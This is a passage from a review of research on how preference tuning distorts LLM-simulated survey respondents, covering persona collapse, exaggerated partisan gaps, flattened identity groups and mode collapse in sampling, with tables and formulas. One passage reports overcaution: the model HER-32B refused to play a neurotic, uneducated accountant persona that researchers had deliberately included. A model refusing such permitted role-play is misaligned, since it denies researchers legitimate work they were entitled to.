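A model's default can also be a correct belief, which is desirable in an assistant but a problem in a simulated public that should include people who are wrong. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with ten ChatGPT agents and 15 topics with known answers, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. Each agent had a name, a demographic profile, a political leaning and a starting opinion, with starting opinions spread evenly from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

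At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet, another read it and reacted, and a classifier turned the reaction into a number on the same scale. The researchers ran every topic once with a true claim and once with its false opposite. In some runs, they also told the agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what supports one's existing views. The table gives the final opinions, averaged over the 15 topics. Opinions started with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49.

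| Claim | Instructed confirmation bias | Mean opinion | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | None | −1.33 | 0.60 |
| False | Weak | −0.96 | 0.87 |
| False | Strong | −0.90 | 1.24 |
| True | None | +0.52 | 0.66 |
| True | Weak | +0.56 | 0.95 |
| True | Strong | −0.10 | 1.52 |

Without the extra instruction, the agents came to reject false claims and, less firmly, to accept true ones. When all ten started strongly convinced that global warming is a hoax, they ended at −1.3. They moved less when all ten started by strongly denying that warming is real, going only from −2 to −1.2. Chuang and colleagues checked the classifier against human ratings and found no systematic bias, so they suspect that training teaches models to refute falsehoods more than to endorse truths.

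The instruction to show strong confirmation bias restored most of the original spread, but on false claims it left the mean at −0.90.

The most relevant result for survey research comes from a control condition in which the agents never talked to each other. The researchers asked each persona for its opinion ten times, and the answers still tended to move towards the truth. So the pull doesn't depend on social influence, and it may contribute to the large errors on conspiracy beliefs in SimBench.

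GPT-4 and Vicuna, an open chat model, behaved similarly. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF may be why the agents converge on the truth. They used only models trained with RLHF, so they could not check this against a base model.

The strength of the pull varies between newer models. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) fitted classical equations of opinion change to networks of language models. These equations predict an agent's next opinion partly from its neighbors' opinions. Adding a bias term, which represents the model's own pull on a topic, improved the predictions more than any other mechanism tested. Llama 3.1 agents responded almost entirely to this bias, while Qwen3 agents were the most responsive to their neighbors.

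### One view for every respondent

The agents in both simulations started with an explicit position. In silicon sampling, the prompt often gives only a person's traits and the model has to infer the position, so the model's default views can influence the answer more. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied this case with 100 real respondents to the World Values Survey and 16 questions on gender, politics and religion. It tested the tuned models GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 and Qwen3.

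With a plain prompt, the models matched a respondent's exact answer 28 to 41 percent of the time, depending on the model and subject. When the researchers counted only whether the respondent agreed or disagreed, the models matched 52 to 73 percent of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference.

Low exact scores don't by themselves show that a model simulates people badly. Suppose that people with the same traits split 40/30/20/10 on a question. A perfect simulator, which answers in those proportions, would match a randomly chosen person only 30 percent of the time, while a model that always gave the most common answer would match 40 percent of the time. Scoring models on individual accuracy therefore favors those that give too narrow a range of answers, which makes a simulated poll less accurate.

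Yu and colleagues get their more useful evidence from a method they call ClaimSim. For each trait, such as being male or Protestant, the model writes five claims that someone with that trait might make about the question. It then summarizes the claims, including any contradictions, and uses the summaries to answer as a person with all of the traits. If the model has learned how opinion varies with background, this method should reveal it.

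On half of the questions, the claims supported the same side whichever trait they were based on. The problem was worst in politics, where the models produced conflicting claims for only 15 percent of questions, compared with 60 percent on gender and 100 percent on religion. Conflicting claims didn't always help. One respondent, a man born in the 1970s with a mid-level education, had agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. ClaimSim produced a claim supporting this view based on his sex and one opposing it based on his education, and the model still answered that he disagreed.

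By Wasserstein distance, ClaimSim came closest of the three methods to the real distribution of answers in five of nine combinations of model and subject, and did worst in the other four.

Not all of the fixed views are left-wing. In the paper's examples, the models supported government video surveillance in public places whoever the respondent was, and consistently agreed that being a housewife is as fulfilling as working for pay. This fits the changes in direction between topics that Boelaert and colleagues found.

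Yu and colleagues blame RLHF for entrenching these viewpoints, but all three of their models were tuned, so their results can't separate its effect from that of the training text. An appendix also complicates the claim that the models ignore demographics, since it shows that they did respond to the description, though often without changing sides. In 66 percent of comparisons between two demographic groups, the distributions of attitudes differed by a Wasserstein distance of at least 0.05. That can be a small difference, since moving one answer in 20 by one option is enough to produce it.

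### Raters, guidelines and reward models

In preference tuning, a lean towards certain views could come from the raters, the guidelines they follow, or what the reward model learns from their ratings. The evidence for each is indirect.

The raters' bias is an obvious possible explanation. A slide deck by Eckman, Kern and colleagues (2024), *The Science of Data Collection*, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2023 that this was the bias that worried him most. Rater bias would fit the relative shift towards liberal and well-educated Americans in OpenAI's early tuned models. There is also good evidence that the choice of raters changes the training signal. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the raters who gave the most inconsistent answers, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6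 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. But these were judgments of harm, and changing them doesn't necessarily make a model more liberal.

Outsiders can rarely check who the raters were. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no open model as of 2026 comes with both all of its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Many teams use feedback from another AI system or an existing reward model instead of collecting ratings from people. In those cases, human raters' politics can affect the tuned model only indirectly, through the system that provides the feedback.

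Guidelines seem at least as important, because raters often apply someone else's standard. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, compare RLHF to survey research and to content moderation. Like a survey, it collects judgments from a sample of people and aggregates them. But developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behavior and filter out disagreement or collapse it into one signal, much as a platform enforces its rules. D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that RLHF falls short of ordinary survey standards, including a clear definition of the population that the raters represent. They also judge OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards insufficient for outside scrutiny.

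If this is right, one can't infer the raters' politics from the model's. A conservative rater who follows a rubric about avoiding harm might choose the same answer as a liberal one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgment, raters who provide evidence, and raters who have authority to decide. Only some of these roles call for the rater's personal opinion. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes an exception to the usual practice, in which 3,603 people in five countries were told to follow their own opinions rather than an external rubric.

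In one clear case, a training target flattened answers to sensitive questions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that early models often gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising therapy when a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers attributed this to too much weight on harmlessness and partly fixed it by training on more helpfulness prompts. Their explanation doesn't involve the raters' political views.

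The friendly character that developers ask for might itself produce a political lean. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) found a libertarian-left bias in both models, along with self-reported personality traits that predict progressive views in people. The paper suggests that the traits may cause the bias, but it doesn't test this. It also found that GPT-4 could take on political roles that conflicted with its default lean, so such a lean doesn't always prevent a convincing persona. GPT-3.5 had trouble distinguishing libertarian roles from authoritarian ones.

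*SEAL*, by Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, measured which features of an answer raised the reward model's score in one open training pipeline, and found harmlessness, privacy and helpfulness among the strongest. Different reward models can also rank the same answers differently. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of chosen and rejected answers. Two general-purpose reward models scored the chosen answer higher in 73.0 and 74.6 percent of pairs, but a scorer trained on safety data did so in only 45.2 percent. Which answer scores higher therefore depends on the values the reward model has learned, though neither study measured political lean.

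A model can acquire a lean without any of these three sources. Taubenfeld and colleagues moved Mistral's default a long way with 2,000 example answers and no raters or reward model, and Rozado also steered models to chosen political positions with modest amounts of example text. Some of the lean may predate tuning, since base models in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study matched Democrats better than Republicans on economic questions. To separate the raters' effect from that of the guidelines, a developer would have to tune the same base model several times, changing only one of the two each time.

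## How do tuned models distort the differences between people and groups?

A model's default views shift the average opinion of the groups it simulates. Tuned models also tend to make the members of a group too similar, and they often exaggerate the differences between groups. Both errors can have the same cause, and the overall result of a simulated poll may not reveal either.

Suppose half of a population are Democrats and half are Republicans, and a model gives every simulated respondent the most common answer in their party. The table shows the results for two yes-or-no questions.

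| | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Gap between parties | Everyone in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax question, people | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 50% |
| Tax question, model | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 50% |
| Road question, people | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 70% |
| Road question, model | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 100% |

On the tax question, the model removes all disagreement within each party and makes the gap between the parties five times too large, although its overall result is exactly right. Party explains 4 percent of the variance in people's answers but all of the variance in the model's. On the road question, where most people in both parties give the same answer, the model erases the gap. So a model that relies too heavily on the most common answer can exaggerate some group differences and remove others, and researchers have found both effects.

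### Exaggerated partisans

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three tuned models the demographic and political profiles of respondents to three US surveys. In every combination they report, the gap between the parties was too large and the spread within each party was too small. The table covers the one survey that all three models answered, which has 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. A value of 1 matches the human sample.

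| Ratio to the human value | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |

In the last row, the simulated respondents' views on climate policy and veterans' care were much too strongly correlated. Most real people form opinions issue by issue, and consistent partisanship is concentrated among the politically engaged. A researcher who checked one question at a time would miss this distortion.

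GPT-6.1-Sol had the largest errors, but the comparison between models isn't quite fair. GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, so it could match each answer to the earlier ones. The other two models answered each question separately.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* reports that political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67 percent in a model's simulated answers. The four chat models tested also inflated gaps between groups two- to fourfold. A team that used them to decide which group to target would choose the wrong one in 50 to 72 percent of cases.

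Exaggerated gaps between groups and too little spread within them compound when researchers measure a difference in standard deviations, as they often do in experiments. GPT-6.1-Sol's party gap was 2.23 times too large and its spread within parties was 0.41 of the human value, so the standardized gap was roughly 5.4 times too large. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of simulated experiments, reports that simulated effects are larger on average than human ones and that several comparisons found too little variance.

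Other results suggest that tuned models lose differences between people and groups. *Necessary for What?* (2026) examined group differences in real Pew data and stated the relevant attribute in the prompt. The median simulated difference was 64 percent of the human one for Qwen3.5 27B and 15 percent for OLMo 3.1 32B. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that models took the same side on half of their questions, whatever the respondent's traits.

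These findings don't necessarily conflict with the evidence that models exaggerate partisans' views. Party and ideology are unusually strong cues, and a model may exaggerate their effects while almost ignoring age or education. A model can also get the direction of a difference right but its size wrong. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, the simulated group differences had the right direction on three of the four demographic axes tested.

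How much a model's answers vary also depends on the question. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), the spread of GPT-4o's answers to World Values Survey questions ranged from zero on one question to slightly more than the human spread on another.

### Persona collapse

In principle, detailed personas should keep a model from treating people as interchangeable members of a party. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Chameleon's Limit* with 1,144 personas, each defined by 26 attributes such as age, country, occupation, hobbies and personality traits. They say a simulated population shows "persona collapse" when its members behave too much alike despite their different descriptions.

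Eight tuned models played each persona in three tasks: a personality questionnaire with 44 statements, judgments on 131 moral dilemmas, and free-text self-introductions. A group of 2,058 real Americans also answered the questionnaire.

One person's 44 answers can be treated as a point in a space with 44 dimensions, which makes a population a cloud of points. Xiao and colleagues measured the shape of this cloud in three ways:

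- Coverage is the share of real people who have a simulated person nearby. The cutoff for "nearby" is the distance to one of that person's closest human neighbors.
- Uniformity compares the distance from random locations to the nearest simulated person with the distance between simulated people. A value near 0.5 indicates a natural scatter, and a value near 1 indicates tight clusters.
- Complexity estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in around each point. It would be about 1 if everyone lay along a line.

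The table gives the results for six of the models. The last two columns show how well a model followed the assigned personality traits and how far apart it placed people with high and low levels of a trait.

| | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity | Persona fidelity | Gap between high and low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
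| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

No model came close to the human population on all three measures. A single measure of diversity would be misleading. For example, answers from MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, were varied and well scattered, but almost entirely outside the region that real people occupy. A larger simulated sample wouldn't solve the problem, because raising the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely improved any model's coverage or complexity.

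Extra training in role-play didn't help either. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on literary characters, gave the neutral "3" for 84 percent of its questionnaire answers. Similar training lowered the coverage of Qwen3-32B from 0.64 to 0.56, and HER-32B, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, reached only 0.38. These models all started from a tuned version, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of assistant training.

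### Does following a persona closely exaggerate it?

Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of five personality traits. Xiao and colleagues defined fidelity as the rank correlation between the assigned level and the questionnaire score. They measured the gap between high and low personas with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

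Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 produced a gap of more than 6. Xiao and colleagues note that personality differences between human groups are usually between 0.1 and 0.5, and that psychologists would call even 2 "huge".

This comparison makes the exaggeration look worse than it is. High and low personas differ by definition on the trait being measured, which isn't true of groups such as men and women. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds are about 4.1 within-group standard deviations apart, and the top and bottom tenths about 8.5. Qwen3-32B's gap of 13.7 is too large even for the tenths, but Llama-3.1-8B's 7.8 could be realistic if "high" and "low" mean the top and bottom tenths. The tradeoff also comes partly from how fidelity and the gap are measured, because moving the high and low groups apart tends to raise both.

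On the moral dilemmas, the models had almost the opposite problem. Political ideology explained at most 0.5 percent of the variance in any model's judgments, and Qwen3-4B gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas on 17 of the 131 dilemmas. CoSER-Llama-8B, whose answers were the most clustered on the questionnaire, used the widest range of answers on the dilemmas.

Without human answers to the dilemmas for comparison, it isn't clear how much ideology should have mattered. And the prompt's instruction to judge as an "impartial, third-person observer" probably weakened the personas. But the results do show that the variety in a model's answers on one task is a poor guide to the variety on another.

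### What remains of a persona in free text

When the models introduced themselves in character, they mentioned some attributes far more often than others. On average, 89 percent of introductions indicated the persona's gender, 86 percent its country, 57 percent its politics, 30 percent its age and 23 percent its social class. A simulated society might therefore look diverse in nationality but include few people who talk about being poor.

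The low figure for class is hard to interpret because a persona can reveal its class through a job or a neighborhood, which a keyword search misses. The figure for gender may be too high because the keywords for men include "he" followed by a space, which also matches "the" unless the search respects word boundaries.

Xiao and colleagues had each persona introduce itself three times to check whether the variety came from differences between personas. For MiniMax-M2-Her, only 17 percent of the variation in features such as vocabulary and emotional tone was between personas, and the rest was between introductions by the same persona. Qwen3-4B's personas were much more consistent, with 51 percent of the variation between personas, but nearly 14 percent of the model's introductions opened with the same sentence template.

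This distinction matters for surveys because real disagreement consists mostly of stable differences between people. A model could produce a realistic spread of answers by making each simulated respondent answer inconsistently, and a single poll wouldn't reveal the inconsistency.

Sometimes a model refused to play a persona. HER-32B rejected an accountant with no education, high neuroticism and low agreeableness, partly on the grounds that these traits were a poor fit for a stable accounting career. Xiao and colleagues had deliberately kept such combinations because some real accountants are neurotic and disagreeable.

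### More attributes can bring personas closer together

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that adding detail to simulated people made them less distinct in the internal states of several models, although researchers often assume the opposite. They started with personas with only an age and a gender, then added education, decision style and background one at a time.

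At each stage, the models answered questions about topics such as advertising, web design and lifestyle. The researchers averaged the last layer's activations over each persona's answers to get one vector per persona, then calculated the average distance between these vectors. They call the shrinking of this distance "persona manifold collapse". Unlike most work on this subject, the study included base models.

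| Model | Age and gender only | All five attributes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 4.10 | 3.17 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 7.81 | 3.60 | 54% |
| Qwen-72B, base | 9.13 | 5.97 | 35% |
| Qwen-72B, tuned | 14.38 | 5.90 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | 8.23 | 5.82 | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, tuned | 14.19 | 6.43 | 55% |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that alignment training amplifies the collapse. The distance between personas did shrink by a larger percentage in tuned models, but this is because their personas were 1.6 to 1.9 times as far apart as those of base models before further attributes were added. With all five attributes, the distances were about the same in both. Tuning may therefore exaggerate the difference between, say, a young man and an old woman, and further details then reduce it.

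Even this reading is tentative, because two networks may not represent differences on the same scale. The paper also gives two values for the tuned Qwen-72B with all five attributes, 5.90 in the results table and 9.79 in a figure caption. If 9.79 is correct, the reduction would be only 32 percent, slightly less than the base model's.

Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause. For the tuned Qwen-72B, the average distance stayed between about 13 and 15 when the researchers expanded the same attributes from 15 tokens to 2,050.

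They also tested whether groups that disagree strongly in real life gave different answers when a model played them. On OpinionQA, the correlation between human and simulated disagreement was 0.30 for the base version of Qwen3-8B and 0.26 for the tuned one. For Qwen-72B, it was 0.14 before tuning and −0.12 after. The two versions of Llama have the same correlation to four decimal places (−0.2646), which may be a copying error.

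These correlations are much lower than the 0.61 to 0.75 that Grief-Albert and colleagues found for base models. One likely reason is that Bhattacharyya and colleagues selected pairs of groups with large disagreements. Human disagreement therefore varies less across these pairs, which tends to lower the correlation.

Simple personas also did better when models predicted whether a company's tweets would get high or low engagement. Models given personas with only an age and a gender were right about 62 percent of the time, compared with about 53 percent for detailed customer profiles and about 50 percent for random guessing. But the detailed profiles described a brand's ideal customers, who may not resemble the people who see its tweets, so detail alone may not explain the gap.

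### Easier to steer but less varied

A person's opinions often don't match the stereotype of their group. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, calculated from Pew data that 44.5 percent of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

To test whether models can play such people, they combined a group label with a stance, for example a liberal who supports higher military spending. Each model wrote 50 statements per persona, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned stance. A model's steerability is the share of its statements that did.

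The models were 9.7 percent less steerable when the stance was unusual for the group. The effect was largest for politics, where average steerability fell from 92.5 to 75.9 percent. In some failures, the model wrote in favor of the stereotypical position even though the prompt stated the opposite.

Preference tuning made models easier to steer. Among models built on Llama 2, average steerability was 81.1 percent after training on example answers alone, 87.8 percent with DPO and 90.3 percent with RLHF. RLHF improved steerability more for stances associated with liberals and women than for those associated with conservatives and men.

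The statements also became more alike. Liu and colleagues measured the diversity of the statements as the average distance between their sentence embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. At 70 billion parameters, diversity was 0.535 after training on example answers, 0.478 with DPO and 0.415 with RLHF. GPT-3.5, the most steerable model tested, had a diversity of 0.186.

This is decent evidence that preference tuning narrows how a model expresses a given view. It doesn't directly show a loss of opinions, because the prompt fixed the stance and the diversity score counted only statements that supported it. The RLHF models were also trained on different data from the other two kinds, so RLHF alone may not explain the change at the last step of the comparison.

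### Identity groups as outsiders describe them

Models can also misrepresent how members of a group would answer. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four language models with 3,200 people across 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others as they imagined a member would.

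For each group, the researchers checked whether the models' free-text answers were closer to those of members or outsiders. When asked what life is like for the group in America, models answering as a White person gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of 24 combinations of model and measure. The same was true in 18 combinations for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people.

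When GPT-4 was asked to respond as a person with impaired vision, one answer about immigration mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suspect that models give such answers because people rarely state their identity when they write online, so text that names a group is often written about its members rather than by them. Using a typical name in the prompt, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man" often brought the answers closer to those of group members.

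The answers also varied too little on nearly every measure. In a set of 100 responses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of five answer categories. This count may be slightly misleading because people classified their own responses, whereas GPT-3.5 classified the models'. But the models' answers also varied less on measures based on the text itself. When GPT-4's temperature was raised to 1.4, its answers turned into nonsense before they became as varied in meaning as people's.

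Wang and colleagues attribute this flattening to the pretraining objective, which they say rewards a model for producing the most likely text. This explanation is doubtful, because that objective penalizes a model for assigning too little probability to less common continuations. Choosing only the most likely tokens during generation would flatten the answers, but the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.

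Safety training can't be the whole cause either. The developers of Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, one of the four models, removed moralizing replies from its training examples, but its answers were still too uniform. Instruction tuning could still be a cause, since this model was tuned too.

### The missing base models

Most of this evidence can't show that tuning causes the distortions, because the studies didn't test base models for comparison. These include the work of Wang, Liu and Bang and their colleagues, and *When Synthetic Users Fail*. Xiao and colleagues list the missing comparison as a limitation. They argue that base models can't reliably follow an instruction to adopt a persona, so a base model's poor result could reflect a failure to role-play instead of the absence of tuning.

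A base model doesn't need an instruction to simulate a person. It can continue a text in which the person is already speaking, such as the backstories in *Out of One, Many* or the interview transcripts that Grief-Albert and colleagues used. With those transcripts, base models produced group differences about 0.7 times as large as those among humans, while tuned models produced differences about twice as large as the human ones.

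Part of this contrast may come from the prompt, because the tuned models received an instruction instead of a transcript. Testing the base and tuned models with both prompts would separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the prompt.

Researchers can attribute the loss of variety within a persona to tuning more safely than any other effect, since it appeared in all three of Grief-Albert and colleagues' matched pairs. The evidence that tuning pushes groups apart is weaker. It comes mainly from one poll about economics, and Lyman and colleagues found a partisan difference that tuning largely removed.

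None of these studies measured whether base models also link unrelated opinions too closely or leave out social class. The tendency to sound like an outsider may well predate tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect that it comes from who writes about whom online, and if so, a base model would learn it from the same text.

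## Where in training is the spread of answers lost, and why?

To simulate a divided public, a model has to vary its answers in the right proportions across separate runs. Jang and colleagues tested this ability on its own by stating the proportions in the prompt. They asked GPT-4o to answer "A" with 70 percent probability and "B" with 30 percent. In 200 runs at a temperature of 1, it answered "A" every time.

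Other targets gave much the same result. With three options at 50, 30 and 20 percent, GPT-4o chose the first in 98 percent of runs. When the prompt asked for 1 or 5 with equal probability and never 2, 3 or 4, it always gave 1. When the researchers swapped the 70 and the 30, the answer changed from always "A" to always "B", so the instruction affected only which single answer the model gave.

GPT-4o was no better at producing random numbers. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 percent of runs. When the prompt ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52 percent of runs. It therefore doesn't help to have the model write a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer, with anything below 0.7 meaning "A". All 200 numbers GPT-4o wrote for this task were between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was again always "A".

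This is an extreme case of mode collapse, in which a model concentrates its probability on one or a few outputs when many are plausible. Forum users were already describing it in 2022. GPT-4o has no public base version, so these results alone can't show that tuning caused the collapse.

### Base models and their tuned versions

Jang and colleagues therefore compared three smaller base models with their tuned versions on five targets: an even split over five numbers, a fair coin, a 70/30 split, and two uneven splits over five options. The table gives the average total variation distance from the target and two reference points derived from the targets.

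| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Uniform baseline | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Always the likeliest answer | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The tuned version of Qwen2.5 scored exactly what a model would score if it always gave the same answer and that answer was one of the most likely options. The other two tuned models' scores were partway to that score.

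The base models, however, did no better on average than the uniform baseline, which ignores the instruction. On both uneven five-option targets, all three had errors above 0.20, the researchers' threshold for failure. They weren't answering at random, since Mistral's base version had an error of only 0.03 on the 70/30 target, compared with 0.20 for the uniform baseline. On the same target, the tuned version of Llama had a lower error than its base version, 0.02 compared with 0.15. The base models clearly kept more spread than the tuned ones, but they were not good at producing the spread that the prompt requested.

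The comparison also changed two things at once, the training and the prompt. Base models don't reliably follow a bare instruction, so they got three worked examples before each question. The tuned models got the instruction without examples, in their usual chat format.

### How the error grows with tuning

Jang and colleagues could locate the increase because OLMo 2 is available from every stage of training. The 7-billion-parameter base model had an average error of 0.236. Training on example answers raised it to 0.321, DPO to 0.411, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers to 0.442. The first two stages contributed about equally, and the third much less. But each stage started from the previous stage's model, so these figures don't show what DPO would do if applied directly to the base model.

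More training alone doesn't seem to reduce the spread of answers. Qwen2.5-Coder's developer made it by training the Qwen2.5 base model further on trillions of tokens that weren't instructions. Its error was 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version's was 0.540.

The researchers also varied the amount of tuning directly. They subtracted a base model's parameters from those of its tuned version, then added the difference to the base model in steps from 0 to 125 percent. Every version received the same prompt with worked examples, so only the parameters changed.

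| Share of the tuning update applied | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, example answers only: error | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| OLMo 2: probability of the top answer | 0.395 | 0.404 | 0.431 | 0.456 | 0.477 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5, full tuning: error | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5: probability of the top answer | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.849 | 0.947 |

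This is good causal evidence that the change in parameters harms sampling. The tuned Qwen2.5 had an error of 0.540 in chat format and 0.459 here, so the prompt format also accounts for about a quarter of its gap from the base model.

Qwen2.5's error plainly comes from too much certainty. A perfect sampler would give its top answer an average probability of 0.46 on these five targets, and the tuned model gave 0.849. The cause is less clear for OLMo 2. After training on example answers, it gave its top answer a probability of 0.477, close to the ideal, but its error had risen. The model may have become too certain on some targets and not certain enough on others, or it may have favored the wrong options.

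All the base models in these tests have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may not extend to larger ones. Among large tuned models, the degree of collapse varies widely. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 in all 200 runs, while GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, made up only 11 percent of runs. GPT-5.4 still wasn't an accurate sampler, with an average error of about 0.29 on the five targets, but its results suggest that a tuned model doesn't have to collapse as completely as GPT-4o did.

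### Why a higher temperature doesn't help much

Before a model chooses a token, it computes a score for each candidate. At temperature T, a token's probability is proportional to exp(score/T). If two tokens' scores differ by g, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(g/T).

In the 70/30 test, GPT-4o's score for "A" was 14.75 higher than its score for "B". At a temperature of 1, this makes "A" about 2.5 million times as likely as "B". In a 70/30 split, "A" is only 2.33 times as likely, and reaching that ratio would require a temperature of 14.75/ln(2.33), or about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, and at that setting "A" would still come out more than 99.9 percent of the time.

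No single higher temperature limit would fix the problem. The 50/30/20 target had a gap of 3.75, so its first two options would be in the right proportion at a temperature of about 7, while one of the five-option targets would need about 56. A very high temperature would also make every irrelevant token more likely, and Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers were already becoming nonsensical at a temperature of 1.4.

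Stating the target actually made matters worse. Without the instruction, the gap between "A" and "B" was 6.50, less than half as large.

When GPT-4o answered 13 Pew questions as different personas, raising its temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 reduced the error only from 0.479 to 0.463. Meister and colleagues got a larger improvement with GPT-4, but it depended on already having the poll answers.

### The same collapse on poll questions

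The coin-like tests measure sampling without requiring knowledge of the public. To see whether the problem affects silicon sampling, Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 100 five-option questions from OpinionQA. This is the test in which pooled personas had an error of 0.46 and a direct description had an error of 0.22.

For 20 of the questions, they ran five personas 50 times each. In 57 percent of the persona-question pairs, all 50 answers were the same. In 80 percent, one answer came up more than 90 percent of the time. Each persona specified only race, sex, age, education, income and party, so it stood for many people who disagree, and its answers should have varied.

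Copying the personas' six traits from people who had answered each Pew question didn't reduce the error, which was 0.484, statistically indistinguishable from the original 0.46. GPT-4o's direct descriptions were more accurate than the pooled personas even on the 25 questions it described worst, with an average error of 0.339 compared with 0.494, so their advantage wasn't limited to familiar questions.

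The Pew poll result is more informative than the description results for the artificial targets because GPT-4o had to supply the information itself. It described the artificial distributions almost perfectly, with an average error of 0.03, but the prompt had already stated them, so it needed to do little more than copy.

When GPT-4o wrote a list of 20 answers in one reply, it matched the artificial targets as well as when it stated percentages. For the fair coin, heads and tails tended to alternate, and the order of the answers was nearly identical from one list to the next, so the lists weren't 20 random draws. When the researchers asked for a list of just one answer, the collapse returned. A list is therefore another way of describing a distribution, which explains why it can succeed where separate runs fail.

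Jang and colleagues didn't run base models on the poll questions, so the evidence that base models give a better spread of opinions still comes mainly from Grief-Albert and colleagues' matched pairs.

### How preference tuning amplifies a majority

The mathematics of preference tuning gives one reason to expect a collapse. In RLHF, the developer looks for the answer probabilities P(a) that maximize

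Σ P(a) r(a) − b Σ P(a) log(P(a)/P₀(a))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the base model's, P₀. The number b sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

At the maximum, shifting a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another can't increase the total. The effect of adding a little probability to answer a is r(a) − b log(P(a)/P₀(a)) − b, so this quantity has to be the same for every answer. Solving for P(a) gives

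P(a) ∝ P₀(a) × exp(r(a)/b)

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, since every answer that was possible in the base model keeps a probability above zero. This is true, but the probability can become so small that a pollster would never see the answer in a sample of any practical size.

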